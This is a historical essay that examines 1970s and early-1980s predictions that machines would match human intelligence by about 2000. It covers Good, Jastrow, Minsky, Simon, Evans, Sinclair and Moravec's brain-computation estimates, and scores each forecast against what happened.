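# Forecasts from the 1970s that machines would match human intelligence by about 2000, and how they turned out

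## What was predicted and how such a forecast can be checked

Between about 1970 and 1984, a few scientists and science writers predicted that computers would equal or overtake the human mind by about the end of the century. The strongest version of the claim is in *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, a 1978 essay in Time magazine by Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and used computers daily in his work. Jastrow wrote that in the 1990s the compactness and reasoning power of a silicon intelligence would "begin to match that of the human brain".

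Three other people made similar forecasts: I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker; Hans Moravec, a young robotics researcher at Stanford University; and Christopher Evans, a British psychologist who wrote about computers for the general public. By the end of 2000, nobody had built any of the machines the four described.

The forecasts did not all describe the same machine. Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work an ordinary adult can do. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. In 1965 he called its arrival before the end of the century "more probable than not", according to *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016). That study, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, traced many early predictions to their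 original sources.

The forecast horizon is the number of years from when a forecast is made to the date it names. Jastrow's was twelve to twenty-one years. A conditional forecast holds only if something else happens first, such as a large funded programme. For example, Marvin Minsky, a leading researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a Fortune journalist that a computer able to hold a reasonable conversation might be ten years off, or five if researchers worked hard, but "if we loaf, we may never have it" (Burck, 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*).

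### What AI programs could do in the 1970s

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that people would call intelligent if a person did them. By the late 1970s the field had some real but uneven successes, which Moravec (1978) listed in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. Arthur Samuel's checkers program occasionally beat champions. Chess programs regularly played at a good amateur level, and in March 1977 one from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against a field of strong club players. A team at MIT had spent ten years on Mathlab, a system that handled algebra, trigonometry and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those subjects. Other programs understood written English with limited grammar and vocabulary, or interpreted spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words. A vision program could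 tell whether a screw was at the end of a shaft.

Moravec wrote that computers did worst at seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning, the things people do most naturally. He blamed the hardware, which he thought was a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at these tasks.

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, wanted an outsider's opinion of AI before it paid for more research. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in the field. Lighthill spent thirty-nine days on the question, according to the expenses claim that Agar (2020) cites in *What is science for?*, and delivered his report in 1972. The council published it in 1973.

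In his 1973 survey, *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill sorted the field into three parts. Researchers in "advanced automation" wanted machines for particular jobs, and researchers on the nervous system used computers to model how brains work. He thought both had achieved something, though less than they had hoped. The third part was a "bridge" between the other two, made up of general-purpose robots and problem-solving programs, and he found almost nothing in it to praise. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs, and masters beat them easily. Programs needed large amounts of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of markedly different shapes. He concluded that a general-purpose program, the field's long-term goal, seemed "as remote as ever".

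Lighthill singled out one general cause, the "combinatorial explosion". If a chess position offers about thirty legal moves, each further move a program looks ahead multiplies the positions it must examine by about thirty, so a computer thirty times as fast can look only one move further. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion quickly cancelled out any gains from more computer power. The programs that worked, such as one that inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements, avoided this problem because their programmers had built in extensive human knowledge of one narrow subject.

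If Lighthill was right, faster computers alone would not bring human-level machine intelligence, and forecasts based mainly on computer speed used the wrong measure. But the chess evidence is more mixed than he made it look. The program that won in Minnesota ran on a computer about twenty times as fast as those chess programmers had used before, which suggests that speed could help a good deal in at least one narrow game, though one tournament is little evidence about common sense.

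Lighthill also reported that some "able and respected scientists" had written to him in 1972 that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and that an all-purpose intelligence was possible as early as the 1980s. He did not name them, though his list of the people he consulted includes Good and Minsky. Most people who studied general problem-solving programs had instead concluded that nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system able to learn from a large store of knowledge, and Lighthill agreed with them.

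His report led to a rapid loss of funding for basic AI research in Britain, as Bushell (2025), an archivist at the Royal Society, recounts in *Brain boxes*. The British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to an overview in a later copy of Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). It is unclear how much of this was Lighthill's own doing, since Agar found that the council had given him a preliminary steer. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency also cut its AI spending around 1973. Historians differ on how deep the slump was there. Muehlhauser cites Nils Nilsson, himself an AI researcher, who held that the promise of applications kept overall funding up and counted 1975 to 1985 as boom years. Jastrow, Moravec and Evans made their forecasts after the field's first great disappointment, when Lighthill's verdict was already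 public.

### The earlier forecasts of Simon and Minsky

The disappointment was so large because the founders of the field had promised so much. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave an after-dinner address in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with his colleague Allen Newell. He told the Operations Research Society of America that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon and Newell (1958) published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

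Simon set a ten-year deadline for four predictions that were narrower than his claim about the "visible future", which had no date. A computer would be the world's chess champion, discover an important new mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. He had some grounds for these predictions, because the year before, he and Newell, with J. C. Shaw, had produced a program that found proofs for theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, in at least one case a shorter proof than the book's. The program used "heuristics", rules of thumb that steer the search towards likely paths. In a passage that Myers quotes in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, they argued that three years of research into how people make judgments by such rules would soon make computers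 capable of judgment and intuition.

Psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman, criticised the speech heavily, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein relate in a book chapter on Simon. In a *Letter to the Editor*, one correspondent of the journal that had printed the speech mocked such forecasts, advising forecasters to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. In 1964, three years before the deadline, Simon told Burck that he stood by the forecast, when no chess program played much better than an advanced novice. Five years after the deadline, Lighthill reported that chess masters still beat programs easily.

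Minsky was nearly as hopeful but much vaguer. In 1967 he said he was convinced that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is twenty-five or thirty years, his forecast was for the 1990s, the same decade that Jastrow chose eleven years later. By 1982 Minsky's tone had begun to change, and he called AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001).

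The most famous prediction of the period is another of Simon's. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It is harder to determine whether this was a forecast of human-level machine intelligence by 1980, as it appears to be, than whether it came true.

### Five questions to put to a forecast

Simon's sentence is typical in this respect. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to score. This is a serious problem for forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, because forecasters rarely define the level they mean. The choice of level matters because machines improve unevenly. As Open Philanthropy (2016) pointed out, by the time a machine reaches human performance at the last occupation on a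 list, it will probably be far beyond human performance at many of the others. Two people watching the same machine could therefore disagree by years about when the forecast came true.

Five questions bring most of the vagueness into the open:

1. What did the forecaster claim that the machine would do?
2. By when?
3. Under what condition, if any?
4. With what confidence?
5. By what reasoning?

The first two determine whether a forecast can fail. The third and fourth determine how much a failure should count against the forecaster. Someone who gave a machine a one-in-three chance by 2000 made no great error if it did not come, and someone whose forecast depended on a huge research programme that nobody funded may have made no error. The fifth affects what anyone can learn from the result, since a forecaster can get the date wrong even when much of the argument is right, or get the date right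 by luck.

The claim in Simon's 1960 sentence is hard to interpret. Muehlhauser read the surrounding passage and found that Simon was explaining which jobs people would keep. Simon relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should specialise in what it does relatively best, even if the other party is better at everything. He expected people to keep work in rough and changeable surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, as well as some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level machine intelligence.

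The context softens Simon's forecast, but less than it first appears to. Comparative advantage would leave work for people even if machines could do every job better, so it doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be *capable* of. He separated that claim from the economic question with the words "technologically" and "economically". The phrase "any work" is a better reason for doubt. Simon may have meant that someone could build a machine for each job, not that one machine could do them all. He was also talking about manual work, which the usual definition of human-level machine intelligence leaves out.

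The forecast also fails on the weaker reading. Taking dictation was ordinary office work in 1980, but in 1978 the speech programs on Moravec's list handled vocabularies of only a hundred words.

Simon's deadline is clear enough: twenty years from 1960 is 1980. Later writers have moved it, and American Heritage gives 1985, probably because he included the essay in a 1965 book. Simon didn't make the forecast conditional on a budget or an earlier discovery, and he gave no probability. He wrote "will be capable" without qualification, so the forecast failed outright, whereas one with "perhaps" in it would have been a less serious failure.

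In the passage itself, Simon only referred back to an earlier argument, but the 1957 address shows his reasoning. He believed that psychologists and programmers had begun to work out how people solve problems, and that methods for proving theorems would carry over to the rest of thought. Computer speed played little part in his argument. The failure of his forecast is therefore good evidence against forecasting everything else people do from a few successes in logic and games. It is much weaker evidence against Moravec, who started from the speed of the brain and asked when computers would match it.

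## Public statements by scientists and science writers, 1970 to 1984

Good, Jastrow and Clive Sinclair, a British maker of home computers, started from the hardware, as Moravec did. They compared electronic machines with the brain and expected the machines to catch up within a few decades, but they disagreed about how much more work it would take to make a machine of that size think.

### I. J. Good's changing dates

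Good first predicted a date in a lecture to IBM researchers in December 1958. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that "a really useful" artificial brain would take twenty years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about thirteen to thirty years. His guess applied only if somebody built such a brain within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on" (more likely than not).

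He was cautious mainly because the human cortex has a huge number of neurons, or nerve cells. But he expected that within ten years electronic parts might work a million times as fast as neurons, and would be small and cheap. He also thought that engineers could choose intelligently among designs, whereas evolution was wasteful and blind.

By 1962, Good had settled on a single year, 1978, which he offered "for what it is worth" in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser gives the cost as 10^8.7 dollars, plus or minus 1.0 in the exponent, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

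Good based this guess on an argument from evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the "latent intelligence of a small lizard". A machine on the level of a baby would then cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and one on the level of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. Its owners could educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He suspected that programming alone might not be enough, and that engineers might have to add partly random networks, like those in the brain, and train them by demonstration and reward, much as parents train a baby.

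Three years later Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depended on building one early. In the same article, he said the machine would more likely than not arrive within the century. By 1970 his estimate had moved later. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested that the machine would come within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. Muehlhauser found a more exact figure in that paper, "c. 1994 ± 10".

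| Year of statement | What Good expected | Date | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 years (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | A machine at least as bright as the baby Newton, able to design better ones | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the century, more probable than not | Up to 35 years |
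| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (range 1984 to 2004) | 24 years (14 to 34) |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his forecast date for the machine from 1978 to 1994, a shift of sixteen years in eight. To his credit, he published the change eight years before the original date. The "± 10" in the new forecast is hard to score because its meaning is unclear. If Good meant it as an outer limit, he gave the machine until 2004. If he meant one standard deviation, as a statistician well might, he left roughly a one-in-six chance that it would come after 2004.

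Good's best-known argument is about what would happen after people built an ultraintelligent machine, one that could outdo them at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted at organism.earth).

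Good had already sketched the intelligence explosion in 1959. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", and that people would then go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore wanted researchers to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

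The first part of the argument follows from the definition. If a machine beats people at everything intellectual, it beats them at designing machines. The explosion needs something more, because the definition doesn't determine how much each new machine improves on the last or how long the improvement takes. An editor of the 1962 volume added a note to Good's chapter making a related point, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

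The explosion argument does not establish when the first machine would be built. Good based his dates on guesses about how hard it would be to build, and the 1962 version depended heavily on the step from lizard to baby. If that step is a hard research problem and not mainly a matter of money, 1978 was far too early. Good allowed that he could be wrong, and wrote in the same chapter that machines might hit a ceiling and remain "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval". Such machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired. He thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling.

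### The disputed quotation in Life magazine

In 1970 Life magazine published Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a report on Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Then it would educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. The prediction put the machine's arrival between 1973 and 1978, much earlier than any date Good was then giving.

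Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser collected the evidence. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, both report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal when the article came out. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project, told McCorduck that many of Darrach's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said that his group was switching computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him.

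Darrach described hurrying after Shakey as it rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into each open door. He wrote that the robot then found a platform, pushed a ramp against it and drove up to knock off a block. Crevier, however, wrote that Shakey could barely negotiate straight corridors.

Minsky and Raphael had reputations to protect, so their word alone might not settle the matter. But some of the mistakes are visible in the article itself. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his article. He wrote that computers had a hard time telling spoken words from noise and that no program could cope with a large vocabulary. He also reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes, which makes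 it less likely that Minsky promised a machine that could read Shakespeare in three years.

Minsky's actual view in 1970 is less clear. In the 1997 interview he said he had shared the "realism" of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who thought an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981. McCarthy told a journalist in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years" and depended on conceptual breakthroughs. He said it would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Minsky's undisputed 1967 statement, "within a generation", implies a date in the 1990s. It is probably the better guide to his view in 1970, because it is closer in time to the Life article than McCarthy's 1977 remarks or the 1981 record.

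The three-to-eight-year forecast is therefore not reliable evidence of what Minsky thought. Two other details in the article are more useful. Darrach wrote that when he checked the timetable with other AI researchers, many thought it wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply. His word alone would be weak evidence for this, but Lighthill's unnamed correspondents of 1972 also thought an all-purpose intelligence possible in the 1980s. Darrach also reported that many computer scientists, most of them hardware engineers, considered talk of independent machines "cybernetic hoopla". He had little reason to invent the engineers' scorn, since it weakened his story.

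### Robert Jastrow's argument

Jastrow's forecast, at least, is certainly his own, because Time published it under his name. In the essay, he claimed that computer power had increased tenfold every eight years since 1946. At that rate, it had grown ten-thousandfold by 1978 and would grow another hundredfold by 1994.

In an interview with Penthouse the same year, he gave a different rate, tenfold every seven years since 1950. The blogger Darren D'Addario excerpts the interview in Afflictor's *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them, Are A Newly Emerging Form Of Life*. Both versions yield ten-thousandfold growth by 1978, but between 1978 and 2000 the slower rate multiplies power by about 560 and the faster one by about 1,400.

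Jastrow also counted generations of hardware, with vacuum tubes, transistors, simple integrated circuits and the chips of 1978 as the first four. He expected a fifth in the 1980s, using bubble memories, which store data as tiny magnetised regions, and Josephson junctions, which are superconducting switches. He expected the sixth to arrive in the 1990s and begin to match the brain. This count adds no separate evidence for the date, because the parts that define the generations produced the growth he had already measured.

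Jastrow wrote that the gross size of the human brain had not changed in 100,000 years and that a skull of fixed size could hold only a limited amount of wiring. If computers keep improving and brains don't, computers must eventually overtake them, at least on any measure that applies to both.

The date when computers would match the brain depends on how far behind they started, and Jastrow did not estimate the brain's computing power. At his rate of growth, computers would match it in the 1990s only if the best machines of 1978 were already within a factor of about 400. Moravec, in the same year, thought they were 100,000 to a million times too slow for the tasks they did worst. Closing that gap at Jastrow's rate would take 40 to 48 years, which moves the date to between 2018 and 2026.

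Jastrow may have thought the gap was small because he had a high opinion of the computers he knew. He wrote in his essay that the best models could follow an argument, ask sensible questions, improve with experience, compose "pleasing poetry and music" and hold "somewhat distracted" conversations in which people mistook them for humans.

The programs on Moravec's list from the same year were much more modest, with limited grammar and small vocabularies. A program may fool someone for a few minutes without following an argument, and the phrase "somewhat distracted" suggests that Jastrow had noticed something was missing. Four years later, a Fortune journalist quoted by Muehlhauser reviewed the field and concluded that computer "thought" would need several breakthroughs and many more years to rise "above the idiot level".

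Jastrow's account of Arthur Samuel's checkers program has the same fault. He wrote that Samuel had "programmed in the will to win", that the computers then learned very quickly, and that one of them beat a champion who had not lost to a human opponent in eight years. The "will to win" was an instruction to look more moves ahead when losing. It may well have improved the learning, but a search rule in one board game is very different from human motivation. Jastrow nevertheless offered it as evidence that programmers could give computers drives, as nature had given them to our ancestors.

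Jastrow was more careful about what the machine of the 1990s would be like. In the essay, he expected "ultra-intelligent machines" to work in partnership with people, with machines supplying brute reasoning power and people intuition. In the interview that Afflictor excerpts, he compared the machines of the century's end to a newly qualified Ph.D., "very strong, very narrow, with no human wisdom". Such a machine falls short of human-level intelligence, since plenty of ordinary work needs wisdom or intuition, and far short of what Good meant by "ultraintelligent". Jastrow expected machines to surpass people completely and thought the partnership would "not last very long", but he gave no date for its end.

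### Stephen Jay Gould's reply

Jastrow also argued that evolution tends towards greater intelligence, a premise he relied on more heavily in his book *The Enchanted Loom*. He concluded that humanity should expect a more intelligent successor, probably made of silicon. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked the premise in two ways in his April 1982 review of the book in The New York Review of Books.

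Gould first argued that Jastrow's conclusion would not follow even if he had the history of life right. Living things change through reproduction with errors, followed by natural selection. "Computers do not breed", so whatever direction selection gives to life does not carry over to industry. Gould's more important objection was that life shows no such direction. Most multicellular animals are insects, which have long flourished without becoming cleverer. For five-sixths of the history of life there were only bacteria and blue-green algae, which looked much the same after three billion years. Jastrow had called this period a time of "invisible progress".

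Gould also pointed out that Jastrow had left out species that did not fit. In Jastrow's book, monkeys stop changing thirty million years ago while apes keep advancing. Gould replied that there are more than a hundred species of monkey and only about five of ape, and that the small talapoin monkey has a larger brain than any ape after adjusting for body weight. He wrote that evolution is a bush with millions of branches, and that Jastrow had picked the one that leads to us and called it the trend.

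Gould's argument about evolution is clearly stronger than Jastrow's, but his objections barely affect the forecast for the 1990s. Jastrow based that date on the growth of computer power, which Gould did not dispute, rather than on evolution. He had written in Time that, judging by the history of life, a new species would take about a million years.

Gould was rather friendly to that part of the book, which he found "provocative and conceivably correct in outline", though he noted that it filled fewer than thirty pages. He thought wit, wisdom and insight might need only a vast increase in the number of circuits and the connections between them. He accepted that a board of silicon chips might one day surpass the human mind, but he preferred to call this a true break in the earth's history rather than the next step in a long ascent.

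Gould, who had no special knowledge of computers, was conceding that this was possible. To explain how more circuits could produce something new in kind, he used the example of water, which is not half boiling at 50 degrees Centigrade. The example creates a difficulty for Jastrow that Gould's review does not spell out. If intelligence also appears suddenly at a threshold, a steady rise in computer power cannot be used to predict when it will appear unless the threshold is known, and in 1982 nobody knew it.

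### Christopher Evans and Clive Sinclair

Evans published *The Mighty Micro* (*The Micro Millennium* in the United States) in 1979 and presented a British television series based on it. Dunham (2017) lists four predictions Evans made for 2000: printed words would be virtually obsolete, computers would begin to replace schools and teachers, coins and banknotes would almost have vanished, and there would be "substantial and dramatic advances" in artificial intelligence. Evans was unsure only about the pace, and said the changes might come sooner or take a decade or so longer.

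In Dunham's account, Evans predicted that ultraintelligent machines would arrive "eventually", and they appear in a list with collision-proof cars and robotic lawnmowers. If that is right, Evans attached the year 2000 to progress in AI, not to a machine cleverer than people, and writers who say he promised such a machine by 2000 have combined two separate predictions. His American publisher did not clarify this distinction. The back cover of the paperback, which Gizmodo's *The Micro Millennium (1979)* reproduces, advertised "ultra-informed machines" that readers might see in their lifetimes. The publisher's term, "ultra-informed", is much weaker than "ultraintelligent".

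Sinclair (1984), in *Predictions on our computerized future* (Creative Computing, November 1984), predicted that engineers would be able to assemble a machine as complex as the brain in "10 or 20 years perhaps", which means between 1994 and 2004. He put the brain at ten billion cells, each with perhaps a thousand connections. Such numbers used to make people dismiss the idea of a machine with human abilities, he wrote, but electronics was now advancing too fast for anyone to be so sure. He treated making the machine intelligent as a separate problem, which might take "a long time" and would require either the right software or a different architecture.

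A computer has brain-equivalent hardware if its raw speed equals a given estimate of the brain's, even if no one has the programs to make it intelligent. Sinclair counted cells and connections instead of measuring speed, but he also distinguished the machine from its programs. Jastrow had obscured this distinction by writing of "compactness and reasoning power" as if they would arrive together.

The separation makes Sinclair's forecast more sensible and also much harder to disprove. If engineers had built his machine in 2004 and it could not think, that would not have proved him wrong. He was certain that machines would rival and then surpass people, but certainty was easier because he gave no date more specific than "decades, not centuries".

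Sinclair's estimate of the hardware needed is less reliable than its round numbers make it seem. He assumed a thousand connections per cell, while Good in 1962 had assumed that each neuron of the cortex had about a hundred branches for receiving signals. At Jastrow's rate of growth, a tenfold difference in the hardware needed moves the forecast date by eight years. Sinclair's count of cells was also too low, since Muehlhauser puts the number at 86 billion.

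Sinclair also based his optimism on the Japanese government's programme to build "fifth generation" computers, which would deal with concepts instead of numbers, and on the large American programmes started in response. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow problem, were already replacing specialists as stores of knowledge. He expected reaching wise conclusions from scanty data to remain a human ability for longer, "but not forever". He also thought a machine that taught mathematics or Latin might be easier to build than one that played tennis, which fits Moravec's observation that computers did worst at the things people do most naturally.

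### Who put dates in print

Few of these forecasters worked mainly on AI. Good was a mathematician, Jastrow ran a space research institute, Evans was a psychologist and Sinclair sold computers. The two leading AI researchers to whom journalists attributed dates in the 1970s were Minsky, who disowned his, and McCarthy, whose range was five to 500 years. Magazines had an obvious reason to prefer the bolder figures, because they made better headlines.

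The forecasts by Good, Jastrow and Evans were not fully independent. Jastrow used Good's term "ultraintelligent machine" in 1978, and Evans seems to have adopted it too. D'Addario (2013), in *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway*, lists Good among the four guests who discussed the future in the last episode of Evans's series. However, Jastrow's growth curve, at least, does not appear in the 1959 and 1962 papers in which Good gave his dates.

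Selection bias is a serious risk here, because the forecasts that survive in print may differ from those most people held. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 individual forecasts of human-level machine intelligence or something like it, and only three dated from 1971 to 1992. Moravec made two of them, and David Waltz, an AI scientist, made the third. The collection omits Jastrow's forecast, which appeared in one of the most widely read magazines in America, so it is incomplete even for forecasts that were easy to see.

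A bigger problem is that most early AI publications, Muehlhauser found, contain no estimate of how fast the field would move towards human-level machine intelligence. He suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to publish their views than Simon or Minsky had. The printed statements are good evidence that Good and Jastrow held their views, and they preserve enough of the reasoning for a reader to find the weak steps, but they are poor evidence of how many other people agreed. Finding that out required asking researchers who had not volunteered a date.

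## Moravec's calculation of the computing power needed to match a brain

Moravec worked mainly on AI, and he published his calculations. As McCarthy's student at Stanford in the 1970s, he wrote programs to drive a wheeled cart around obstacles, using only a television camera to sense its surroundings. His program needed several minutes to process each picture, so he often waited hours to find out whether a change had improved it. He could not reasonably try ideas that would make the program 10 or 100 times slower, because each test would have taken days or weeks.

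Moravec concluded that the computers were far too slow and tried to work out by how much. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), a memo dated May 1976, he estimated the gap between computer and brain in two ways, from eyesight and from the number of neurons, and then asked when falling prices would close it. He repeated the calculation, with small changes, in the essay that lists the AI programs of the day, dated July 1976 and revised in 1978.

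### The estimate from eyesight

Moravec measured the brain against the PDP-10, the computer most AI laboratories used in the 1970s, which ran at about one million instructions per second (one MIPS). He began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because physiologists had studied it in detail. Cells there perform simple operations on the image, such as picking out edges and motion, and a programmer can make a computer do the same. The calculation has five steps:

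1. The optic nerve contains about a million fibres, so each image has about a million points.
2. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, is a thousand times as deep as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation. If all of it works as hard as the retina, it performs a thousand operations on each image.
3. The eye processes about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second.
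4. A PDP-10 takes at least 160 seconds to perform one such operation on a million points.
5. The visual system is therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast as the computer.

Moravec calculated the 160 seconds from the time for a smaller picture. In the memo, he gave ten seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 points, about a sixteenth of a million, and multiplied by sixteen.

Moravec then cut the gap from 1.6 million to 100,000, arguing that a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He called this reduction "an order of magnitude", or tenfold, but it is sixteenfold. He offered no measurement to support either estimate of the gap.

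Moravec also reached 100,000 by a different route in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). He put the computer's time at about two minutes per operation, or 30 operations an hour. He then divided this into the brain's rate, which he gave as 10,000 operations a second, "or 3 million an hour". But 10,000 a second is 36 million an hour, which makes the gap 1.2 million. This version makes no allowance for skipped operations, so the answer matches the essay's figure only because of the arithmetic error. The same error appears in Moravec (1984), *Robots That Rove*.

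### The estimate from neurons

For his second estimate, Moravec needed a measure of computing that applied to any device. He reasoned that a device computes a lot if it can quickly change into many states, and computes nothing if its next state is completely predictable, as a rock's is. If a device can move to any of N equally likely states in time t, its "compute power" is log₂N divided by t, in bits per second.

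In a millionth of a second, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 accumulators (fast temporary stores) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That gives 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, every millionth of a second, which is 27 million bits per second. Because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result, Moravec subtracted 18.5 million, leaving 8.5 million, which he rounded up to 10^7.

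Moravec assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can change state a thousand times a second. This comes to 4 × 10^13 bits per second. That is 4 million times the rounded figure for the PDP-10 and 4.7 million times the unrounded one, though Moravec gave the ratio as "about a million".

He presented the million as derived in two ways. The estimate from eyesight gives a million only after the sixteenfold cut, and only if vision takes up about a tenth of the brain, as he assumed in *The Endless Frontier*. Without the cut and the rounding, the two methods give 16 million and 4.7 million. They still agree to within a factor of four, which is respectable for such rough work, but the gap is several times as large as the one he used.

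A deeper problem with the neuron estimate is that it counts the brain's individual parts but only the computer's finished instructions. Moravec knew this, and calculated that if engineers could rewire the PDP-10's 100,000 components for each new task, its compute power would be 10^12 bits per second, only forty times less than the brain's. He rejected that comparison because designing circuits takes much longer than writing programs. This is a sensible reason for a programmer to use the larger gap, but it means the gap depends partly on how people choose to use the machine.

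The measure also counts variety whether or not it is useful. Forty billion coins, each tossed a thousand times a second, would score as high as a human brain. The estimate from eyesight is better evidence because it compares nervous systems and computers on the same task.

### What a million PDP-10s would cost

Moravec collected the prices of electronic parts from magazines such as Scientific American and Electronics. A transistor cost $100 in 1951, $1 in 1960, 8 cents in 1965 and a twentieth of a cent in 1976. The price fell 200,000-fold in 25 years, which fits his summary that prices had dropped tenfold every five years.

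In the essay, Moravec priced a million small computers. A simple processor, the LSI-11, sold for under $500 in large quantities, and another $500 bought enough memory to make a machine a little weaker than a PDP-10. A million of these would cost $1 billion. He predicted that costs would fall 100-fold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, which would bring the total down to $1 million. The essay carries two dates, 1976 and 1978, so the ten years would end in 1986 or 1988.

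Moravec based the 100-fold fall on a guess about a new market. Manufacturers were starting to put processors into stoves and washing machines, and would soon put them into cars. He expected mass production to make prices collapse, as he thought it had for transistor radios and pocket calculators. But his own list of prices contains no fall that steep. Transistors became about twelve times cheaper between 1960 and 1965, and a four-function calculator went from $200 in 1970 to $5 in 1976, a fortyfold fall in six years. At the usual rate, his machine would have cost $10 million after ten years and $1 million after fifteen.

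The million processors would also have to work together, so Moravec designed a network in which each could send a message to any other about four million times a second. He based it on a sorting circuit by the engineer K. E. Batcher. The network circuitry needed per processor grows slowly as processors are added, so he expected the network to cost no more than the processors. The network existed only on paper, and in the memo he called his plans for its software "only partly baked".

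Moravec was more cautious in *The Endless Frontier*. There he priced supercomputers, which cost about $10 million each and ran more than a hundred times as fast as a PDP-10. Ten thousand of them would match a brain for $100 billion, "an offer easily refused". He dropped the sudden collapse in prices and kept to tenfold every five years, which gives a 10,000-fold fall in twenty years and a $10 million machine by the start of the new century. (He thought that special-purpose chips might bring the price down to a year's salary in the same time.)

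Supercomputers gave about a hundredth as much computing per dollar as the small machines in the essay. If Moravec had applied the steady rate to the small machines, the $10 million computer would have arrived by 1988, so his choice of machine moved the date by ten years. The growth rate matters as much. At Jastrow's figure from the same year, tenfold every eight years, a 10,000-fold gain in computer power would take 32 years, and the machine would arrive in 2010.

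Moravec had good measurements of computers. He knew the PDP-10's speed and how long vision programs took to run on it, and his record of computer prices covered a quarter of a century. Physiologists had worked out the number of fibres in the optic nerve and much of the wiring of the retina.

Moravec had far less evidence about the rest of the brain than about the retina. He assumed that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, that a neuron is a simple switch and that the brain does no important computing in its chemistry. He admitted that the assumptions behind his neuron estimate were "not unassailable". He also assumed that the price of computing would keep falling and, without discussing it, that somebody would buy the resulting machine for AI research.

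Moravec's forecast of when hardware would match the brain depends only weakly on his estimate of the brain's computing power. If the price of computing power falls tenfold every five years, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the forecast only five years too early, and one that is a thousand times too low makes it fifteen years too early.

### From fast hardware to an intelligent machine

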